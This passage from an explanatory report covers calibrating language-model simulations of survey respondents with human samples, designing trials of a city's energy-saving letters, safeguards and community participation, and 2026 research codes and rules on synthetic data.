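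Better models will raise these figures, but only up to a point, because people are not consistent. Suppose people's answers to a question correlate at 0.6 with their own answers two weeks later. Even a model that perfectly captured each person's usual answer would correlate at only about 0.77 with what they said on a given day, and the 500 interviews would be worth at most about 1,170. A better formula wouldn't help much either. Chen and colleagues show that, for a simple average with plentiful predictions, no unbiased method can make better use of the same predictions unless the relationship between them and human answers is curved.

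A city with many questions can gain more by choosing how many people to ask each one. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, recommend making that number proportional to the square root of the variance left after the correction. If the model's correlation is 0.6 on one question and zero on another, otherwise similar question, the remaining variances are in the ratio 0.64 to 1, so 900 interviews should be divided into 400 and 500. The researchers used past surveys to predict these variances for new questions. On two large datasets, correction alone reduced the average squared error by 3.6% and 1.5%, and better allocation brought the reduction to 11.4% and 10.5%. Part of that gain probably doesn't require a language model, because people disagree more on some questions than on others, and a city can allow for that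 using its old surveys. In the example above, moving from 450 interviews each to 400 and 500 improves the average precision by only about 1%.

The best weight for the simulated answers was zero for 26 of the 68 questions in one dataset and 40 of the 133 in the other, so the simulated answers did not help on about a third of the questions.

### Correcting an experiment

Each group in an experiment needs its own correction. In the earlier example of the neighbour message, real agreement rose from 50% to 53%, while simulated agreement fell from 52% to 51%. If the city measured the simulation's error only among people who saw no message, it would subtract 2 points from both simulated averages and still conclude that the message lowers agreement. Correcting within each group gives (51% + 2) − (52% − 2), which is the true gain of 3 points.

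In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) develop this into a family of methods for randomised experiments. Some use a separate weight for each group, because a model may predict people's ordinary answers better than their answers after a message. Others ask the model about each simulated resident twice, with and without the message, and use the difference. This reduces noise by removing much of the variation between simulated residents.

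The correction reduces the number of people an experiment needs, but the experiment must still be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point effect on a share near 50%, the city needs about 8,700 people without the correction. With it, the city needs about 7,900, assuming a correlation of 0.3 between simulated and human answers in both groups and plenty of simulated answers.

Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* that researchers don't need a new method to use a model's predictions. They can put the predictions into an ordinary regression, alongside facts such as age, and the regression will give the predictions little weight if they are uninformative. The team reanalysed an experiment in which 600 people had to either opt in to green energy or opt out of it. The wording changed their choices by 25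 percentage points. When the researchers used each person's digital twin to fill in what that person would have chosen under the other wording, the estimated effect was −20 points. Using the twins only in a regression kept the estimate at 25 points and reduced its variance by about 14%.

These were survey answers, however. When Arbour and colleagues turned to measured behaviour, the language model's predictions contributed almost nothing, reducing the variance by 1.1% in a trial of marketing emails, where the outcome was a visit to a shop's website, and by 1.3% in a trial of search results on an online platform. In the second trial, each user's recorded behaviour before the experiment reduced the variance by 15.5%. A city testing its mailing would likewise reduce the variance far more by using last winter's meter readings than by using simulated residents.

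### Dividing a budget

Broska and colleagues also offer a way to calculate how to divide a budget between human answers and predictions. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), van Loon and Kanopka's guide to their software, gives an example with a budget of $5,000, where each human answer costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. The best plan uses 970 human answers and 7,500 predictions. It is about as precise as using 1,900 human answers alone, while $5,000 would pay for only 1,000. But the example uses invented data in which predictions and outcomes correlate at 0.77 in one group and 0.64 in the other, well above the correlations researchers have found with real people.

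The formula for the effective sample makes it possible to redo the sum with other correlations. If each simulated resident needs only one prediction, the best ratio of predictions to people is r/√(1 − r²) × √(cost of a person / cost of a prediction). These are the best plans for $5,000 at the same prices:

| Correlation | People | Simulated residents | Worth this many people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 996 | 1,200 | 1,001 |
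| 0.3 | 986 | 5,900 | 1,069 |
| 0.6 | 968 | 15,300 | 1,463 |

In every case, nearly all the money is spent on collecting human data. Calibration is more useful when each human observation is expensive, as with long interviews or home visits. A city that already reads 200,000 meters can measure the effect of a letter for little more than the postage, so it has little reason to simulate the outcome.

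### What the correction throws away

The cancellation that removes a model's bias also removes its forecast of the average. If a model predicts that the neighbour message will add 3 points for everyone, those 3 points appear in both terms and cancel. The model then contributes only its ability to distinguish between people within a group. Language models are weak at this, though they are good at forecasting which interventions have larger effects.

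To use such a forecast, the city has to trust it to some extent. Suppose the city's trial estimates an effect of 3 points with a standard error of 1.5, and a model that has typically been wrong by 1.5 points on past messages forecasts 1 point. Averaging the two gives 2 points with a standard error of about 1.06, the same precision as a trial twice the size. But this works only if the model's errors on past messages are independent of the trial's and a fair guide to its error on this one. Heuristic validation rests on that assumption, which would be much safer under the rigorous version of the check, where the test messages are drawn at random from a list.

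### What the human sample can't supply

Calibration moves the simulated answers towards those of the people sampled, so the result depends on who they are and what they were asked. If the 500 are volunteers who say what they intend to do, the corrected figure of 67% describes the intentions of people like them. Perhaps only 30% would actually run the dishwasher at night. A perfect model of what people say would bring the estimate no closer to 30%, but it would narrow the margin of error and so make the estimate look more trustworthy.

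Wei and Zhu warn that the method doesn't correct for certain kinds of people failing to respond to a survey. Hullman and colleagues describe an extension that combines the method with reweighting. It remains valid if either the reweighting or the model of people's answers is correct. The city would still need to have recorded the characteristics that distinguish volunteers from non-volunteers.

The correction also applies only to the estimate it was calculated for. An estimate that is right for the whole city can still be wrong for tenants. The city would have to measure the error among tenants separately, and a sample with 12 tenants is too small for that. Krsteski and colleagues add that the individual simulated answers stay as biased as before. If an official then asks the simulated residents why they object, there are no human answers to check their replies against. Using the error measured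 on ten messages to correct the estimate for an eleventh is heuristic validation again, because a correction does not carry over to a new message.

### Correcting a model learned from a game

The function f doesn't have to come from a language model. The city could instead fit a behaviour model to records of the town-building game and use it to predict each household's saving from age and household size. It would make these predictions for thousands of households and correct them with meter readings from a random sample. It wouldn't matter that players are young or that virtual coins are worth little, because the players are in neither sample and the game data are used only to fit the model. If the model's predictions are useless, their weight will be close to zero. The model would be useful only if it predicted differences between households that the city couldn't already predict from last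 winter's readings.

The correction helps less with a nudge. In the earlier example, the reweighted game data gave an effect of 4 points when the true effect was 2. A trial on real households would correct the estimate, but the game was meant to make that trial unnecessary.

People's play can also serve as the quick measurement, and this is more promising for navigation than for electricity. Testing someone's sense of direction in the streets takes hours, while a phone game takes minutes. Among the young Londoners whom Coutrot and colleagues tested, the two correlated at 0.46. If that held more widely, 500 people who did both tests and 10,000 who only played would give about as precise an estimate as 626 people tested in the streets. The 500 would have to be a random sample of the same players, and the result would describe only those players. A health service studying everyone over 60 would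 need to recruit both groups from that population, including people who would never have downloaded the game. It would also need a new estimate of the correlation, because the game predicted older people's navigation less well.

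## Safeguards before and during use

Suppose the city corrects its simulation with a proper sample of residents and can predict almost exactly how much each message will save. Those predictions still wouldn't answer tenants who object that nobody consulted them before modelling their behaviour, or that officials never counted cold evenings as a harm.

### Who gets a say in a simulation

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) proposes three conditions for using simulations of whole populations to inform important decisions. One is that officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical outputs. Language models tend to misportray such groups, and better data may not be enough, because past discrimination also shaped the records researchers would use to check the model. For example, if a city has rarely offered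 tenants insulation grants, its records will show few tenants insulating their homes. A simulation in which tenants show no interest in insulation would match those records well. Once that result appears in an official report, later modellers may calibrate their simulations to it.

Luo and colleagues would give such a simulation a significant role only if its developers had checked it against group members' own accounts of their experience, collected the calibration data with their help, and disclosed which differences within the group the model does not capture. Otherwise, the city should leave the group out of the simulation and say so prominently. Leaving the group out avoids a false finding, but officials may then design the policy around everyone else, so the city would still have to learn about the group in some other way, such as interviews.

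The second condition is that a population should participate in any simulation of it. Residents should help choose the scenarios, outcomes and assumptions before anyone builds the model, help check it, and have a formal chance to dispute what officials conclude from it. Showing them the finished results isn't enough. Residents may also notice errors that a technical reviewer would miss, such as simulated tenants turning down a thermostat that only the landlord can adjust.

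When a model's predictions of behaviour disagree with a community's reports, there is good reason to investigate, but the model may still be right. The Californians whom Nolan and colleagues surveyed sincerely misjudged what influenced their own energy use, and meter readings are better evidence of what people do than their own reports. Luo and colleagues therefore go too far when they count any disagreement about behaviour as a failure of the model. Residents' views should carry more weight on which outcomes matter.

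*'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024), which examines language models as stand-ins for people in interview research, makes a similar demand based on the principle of "nothing about us without us". It also warns that community members may find it hard to challenge synthetic data, and that publishing details of a method can create an illusion of accountability.

Accountability is the third condition. If a policy based on a simulation goes wrong, the developer, the agency that commissioned the simulation and the politician who relied on it can all blame one another. Luo and colleagues want an official record of who made each important choice, validation that the commissioning agency doesn't control, and a formal way for affected people to contest the result. They add that American discrimination law requires a decision traceable to an identifiable actor, which is difficult if the important choices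 are hidden in a simulation's design.

They also call on developers to publish voluntary "simulation development and deployment reports". These would record who built a simulation, whom they consulted, how they validated it, who should interpret it, and its successes and failures in each new use. Luo and colleagues expect governments to adopt simulations slowly, which would leave time to agree on norms. But Singapore's officials and American campaigns are already using simulated people, so there may be less time than expected.

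### Accurate models can do harm too

A model of the crowd at a large event could help organisers plan an evacuation or help an attacker injure as many people as possible. Luo and colleagues also imagine a model of immigrants' behaviour, which one government might use to improve services and another to plan deportations. Greater accuracy makes this dual-use problem worse. If the city's simulation correctly identified the households most afraid of having their power cut off, officials could frighten them into using less electricity. The city therefore has to restrict who can use the model and for what, however well it performs.

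Refusing to simulate can also cause harm. Organisers who can't rehearse an evacuation on a computer may learn which exit is too narrow only during a drill or a disaster, and a government that doesn't simulate its policies may end up trying a bad one on real people. The case for simulating is strongest when the alternative is to impose an untested policy on everyone. It is much weaker when the government could ask residents or run a voluntary trial, and simulation doesn't protect people if its errors make a harmful policy look safe.

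Agnew and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2024, concluding that proposals to simulate participants conflict with the values behind research on people. Anthis and colleagues reply that only rigorous empirical tests can establish whether simulation is worthwhile. Such tests can show whether the simulated residents are accurate, but they cannot settle whether the real residents should have had a say.

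People whose answers are used to build a simulation also need protection. The Insights Association's *Code in Action*, guidance from an American trade body for market research, notes that survey participants may not expect their data to help create simulated respondents. It advises researchers to explain this use in plain language, and to consider carefully whether older data are suitable when the original consent didn't cover such use.

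### When a party may simulate a focus group

Political parties face these questions under time pressure. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) advises them to consider the purpose of a focus group, the damage a wrong answer could do, and how closely the simulated voters are based on data about real ones.

If a party wants to learn how voters form and defend their views in conversation, it needs a group of real people led by a human, however low the stakes. Simulated participants agree too readily, drift from their assigned characters and leave out minority views. If the party only wants to compare messages or rehearse an opponent's attack, a simulation may be good enough, depending on the risk.

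| What depends on the result | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Internal learning only | Invented personas, or personas based on voter data |
| Limited decisions that are easy to reverse, such as drafting answers to common questions | Personas based on voter data, with a quick human check where possible |
| Paid advertising or the targeting of voters | A simulation corrected by people to decide what to test, then live groups or experiments before release |

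In an invented example, a party simulates swing voters' reactions to three messages, and message A ranks first. A live group of swing voters then finds message B more relatable. The party simulates attacks on B, finds it vulnerable on cost, rewrites it and tests it on another live group before buying advertisements. The example shows how the rules would work, but nobody has tested whether parties that follow them make better decisions.

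Grounding a simulation more closely in human data doesn't guarantee better predictions of a message's effects, as Li and Ji found when they added similar people's real answers to their prompts. It also requires more personal data, sometimes about political opinions. A live focus group of eight people can reveal that voters misunderstand a message, but it can't measure how many votes the message will win.

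Novelli and colleagues also worry that rival factions within a party could keep commissioning simulations until one supports them, which the paper calls "results shopping". To prevent this, one team should commission the simulation and another interpret it, somebody should have the power to demand a human focus group, and outsiders should audit high-stakes uses. Staff who rely on simulations for several campaigns may also lose the skill of interpreting real conversations, which they will need when a simulation fails.

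The proposed safeguards would ban three uses outright: simulating another party's voters to design attacks, discouraging particular groups from voting, and refining disinformation. The first ban is hard to reconcile with ordinary campaigning, since parties already poll their opponents' supporters before writing attack advertisements. The other two cover conduct that is wrong even without a simulation.

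In Karpas's interview, Jennifer Stromer-Galley of Syracuse University raises the concern that if politicians learn what the public thinks from AI and then repeat it to the public, artificial opinions could shape real ones. No single party's rules would address this.

### Checks before the full mailing

The city's first safeguard is to write down what the simulation is for and how much error the city can tolerate. The Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025), the British government's guide to checking its own analysis, recommends that analysts and the officials who commission their work agree on acceptable margins of error at the start. The city might decide to use the simulation to help eliminate seven of its ten messages but not to set the budget, and to send the full mailing only if a trial shows a saving above 1%. These limits stop an official from treating a simulated 3.5% saving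 as guaranteed. They don't show whether the simulation is accurate, and the tolerance may be wrong. For example, a 1% saving covers the postage but doesn't make up for the harm to a resident who turns the heating down too far.

Next, the city compares the simulation with simpler methods on messages whose effects it already knows. It could use its energy officer's ranking, or a forecast that every letter will save as much as the average past letter. If the simulation does no better, the city can skip the remaining steps. A forecast that the letters will save nothing and a few rival behaviour models are also worth including in the comparison.

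A good result could still mislead the city about a new kind of message. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task-force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) warn researchers not to assume that success in one use will carry over to another, or that past performance will last. Companies can update their language models without notice, so the city should repeat the comparison whenever the model changes. The task force also advises against relying only on a language model to judge another model's output.

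The city should then register its forecast, including the model, the prompt and the predicted saving for each message, before anyone sees human results. Otherwise it could try many versions and remember only the one that turned out right. If 20 useless versions each have a 5% chance of matching the result by luck, the chance that at least one does is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

A British by-election shows why the choice of model belongs in the registration. The University of Salford's *Most AI models predicted a Reform win in Makerfield* (2026) describes a synthetic electorate of 42,265 voters, which researchers presented to several language models. Most models predicted a win for Reform UK, but Labour won by a landslide. GPT-5.4-mini came close to the real result, but one of the researchers pointed out that nobody had a principled way to choose it beforehand. Registration would have exposed a lucky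 choice but wouldn't have made any forecast more accurate.

The city then shows the surviving messages to perhaps 40 residents, chosen at random from the homes due to receive them, and asks what they understand and what they would do. This pilot can reveal that people find the comparison with their neighbours insulting, or that the washing machine tip is impossible in a block with a shared laundry. If 5% of residents would have a particular problem, a pilot of 40 has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. For a problem that affects 1%, the chance is only 33%. Simulated responses may be a poor substitute for the residents who are hardest to recruit, because Rothschild and colleagues suspect that synthetic responses are least accurate for the groups that are most expensive to reach.

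### A small release, measured on the meter

Residents in the pilot can only say what they intend to do, so the city next runs a randomised trial with meter readings. This trial is the first step that measures behaviour in the target setting.

Even a small trial of this kind may need thousands of homes. Suppose the standard deviation of household electricity use is half the average, so a 1% saving equals 0.02 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that saving, the city needs about 39,000 homes in each group (15.7 / 0.02²). Adjusting for last winter's readings reduces this to about 7,500 per group if their correlation with this winter's readings is 0.9.

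The city might test its three finalists and one message picked at random from those the simulation rejected. Without a rejected message, it could not find out whether the simulation discards good ones. One rejected message is little evidence, but the city could test another in each mailing and combine the results. Including a group that receives nothing, the trial would involve 37,500 of the city's 200,000 homes. A measured saving of 2% would have a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that the mailing pays for itself.

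The trial is much less informative about small groups. Suppose one home in 20 has electric heating and a resident over 75. Each arm of the trial would contain about 375 such homes, with a margin of error of about 3 points. A large saving in these homes may mean that the residents are too cold. The city should therefore look for homes whose use falls sharply on freezing nights and phone them, instead of waiting for a problem to show up in the average. The trial could also miss effects that appear only after several months or once every neighbour has received a letter.

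### Stopping, monitoring and appeal

Before the release, the city should decide what would make it stop. If it checks the accumulating results every week for ten weeks and uses the conventional 5% threshold each time, it has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm even if the letters do nothing. A threshold of about 1% at each check lowers that chance to roughly 5%. The city may still prefer the 5% threshold for signs of harm, because missing a real danger could do far more damage than pausing a mailing. It should be stricter about declaring success early, since a result that looks good enough to end a trial is often partly luck.

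Monitoring should continue after the full mailing. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for the UK public sector, covers both tests before launch and checks on live systems for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. The city can detect drift by leaving 10,000 randomly chosen homes out of the mailing for a year. If the saving fades from 2% to 0.5% by the second winter, a comparison with those homes will show it. The city also needs to report results separately for tenants, older residents and light users of electricity, to catch any boomerang effect.

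In each letter, the city should explain how it chose the message and how to opt out, complain or correct a mistake. A household that has been compared with much larger flats, for example, should be able to get the comparison changed. Complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure, but some people will be too ill or busy to write, or won't connect the letter with what happened to them. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

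### Matching the checks to the possible harm

Running every check on a change as small as a reworded reminder would waste money. The AQuA Book recommends scaling assurance to the complexity of the analysis and the risk of its intended use, with extra scrutiny for new methods and for analysis that could significantly affect the public. Reversibility also matters, because an error does less damage if the city can undo it within a week.

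| Decision | Possible harm | Checks before full use | Ways to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording a reminder | Confusion | A few residents read the draft | Send a correction |
| Writing to 200,000 homes about their neighbours' use | Wasted money, some homes too cold | The full sequence | Stop the letters and contact homes at risk |
| Charging more for evening electricity | Bills that some households can't pay | The full sequence, a longer trial, outside validation and tenants' help with the design | Restore the old price and refund the difference |

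Some decisions leave no time for the full sequence of checks. In a sudden cold snap, the city can still hold back the message from a random group of homes. This takes almost no extra time, and comparing those homes with the rest helps the city decide what to do next winter. The city shouldn't hold back a warning that people need for their safety. The officials who approve the message should also know which checks the staff skipped.

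Other decisions are hard to try on a small scale. A political party can't take back an advertisement that millions of people have seen, and a national tax may have to apply to everyone at once. The less a government can learn from a limited release, the stronger its evidence from real people needs to be beforehand. It may still be able to introduce the change region by region.

### The rules in late 2026

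In June 2026 AAPOR's members amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which now states that digital twins and other synthetic responses are not research participants. Under the code, researchers should not call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". They must explain how they generated synthetic responses, report how many responses came from humans, and disclose what AI did and how people checked it. AAPOR has also stopped reviewing the code on a fixed five-year cycle, according to its summary of the changes (2026).

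The code binds AAPOR's members, and the association can investigate alleged violations. It expects other opinion researchers to follow the same principles but can't make them. Members must choose methods suited to their research question, but the code sets no minimum accuracy for a simulation. The task force's checklist adds optional disclosures for studies that others may want to reproduce. Publishers can also apply pressure, as the poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne did with the policy explained in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026).

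The ICC/Esomar International Code (2025), from the International Chamber of Commerce and the research association Esomar, is mandatory for Esomar's members and for members of other associations that adopt it. It requires researchers to tell clients when they use synthetic data or personas, and how much human oversight there was. When they publish findings, they must disclose whether synthetic data played a significant role.

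The code also separates research from direct action meant to change the opinions or behaviour of people whose data the researchers used. Suppose the city interviews 1,000 residents to build digital twins, then uses each twin to choose a letter for the person it represents. Under the code, the city would have to tell those residents about the letters before the interviews and get separate consent. Residents who receive letters but whose personal data was not used in the research would not have this protection, although the letters are meant to change their behaviour too.

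A new edition of ISO 20252, the international standard for market, opinion and social research, came out in 2026 (Daily Research News Online, *ISO Insight Standard Updated*, 2026). It adds requirements for policies on AI and automation and for monitoring their use, according to the Insights Association's *CIRQ Welcomes Newly Revised ISO 20252:2026 Standard*. More than 400 research agencies are certified under the standard, which is voluntary unless a client's contract requires it. ISO's final draft, *Market, opinion and social research, including insights and data analytics*, excludes direct marketing from its scope. The standard could therefore apply to the company that simulates the city's residents, but probably not to the mailing.

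Buyers can ask for more than these standards require. Research World's *World Standards Day 2025* (2025) points them to Esomar's lists of questions for suppliers of synthetic data and AI services. A city could make satisfactory answers a condition of its contract.

The AQuA Book, which is guidance for British government analysts, marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". Analysts either follow a recommendation or explain why they haven't. Someone independent of the analyst must carry out some assurance of every analysis, and a department remains accountable for work done by a contractor. The guidance also covers models whose inner workings nobody can inspect. It is written for central government and its agencies, so it doesn't bind a city council, though a council could adopt it. It defines roles for the people who commission, carry out, check and approve an analysis,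 but none for the people affected by it.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm, either through manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. A truthful letter about neighbours' electricity use is unlikely to break the ban, even if a simulation helped to choose it.

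The Act also sets conditions for testing "high-risk" AI systems on people in real-world settings before the systems go on the market, including a plan approved by the authorities, informed consent, a six-month limit with one possible extension, and the ability to reverse the system's decisions. These conditions wouldn't cover the city's trial, which tests a letter, not a high-risk system. Systems intended to influence how people vote count as high-risk, except for tools whose output voters don't see directly, such as campaign-organising software. A party could argue that this exception covers its simulated focus group, because voters see only the advertisement the group helped to choose. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for such high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

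Most of these rules concern how people conduct research, describe it or build AI systems, and none specifically requires a human trial before a city acts on a simulation. The city could label its synthetic residents correctly, tell everyone how it created them and still post the winning letter to all 200,000 homes without first testing it on real people. A company that builds its own simulation, publishes nothing and belongs to no research association would avoid most of the disclosure rules, although privacy and consumer law would still apply.
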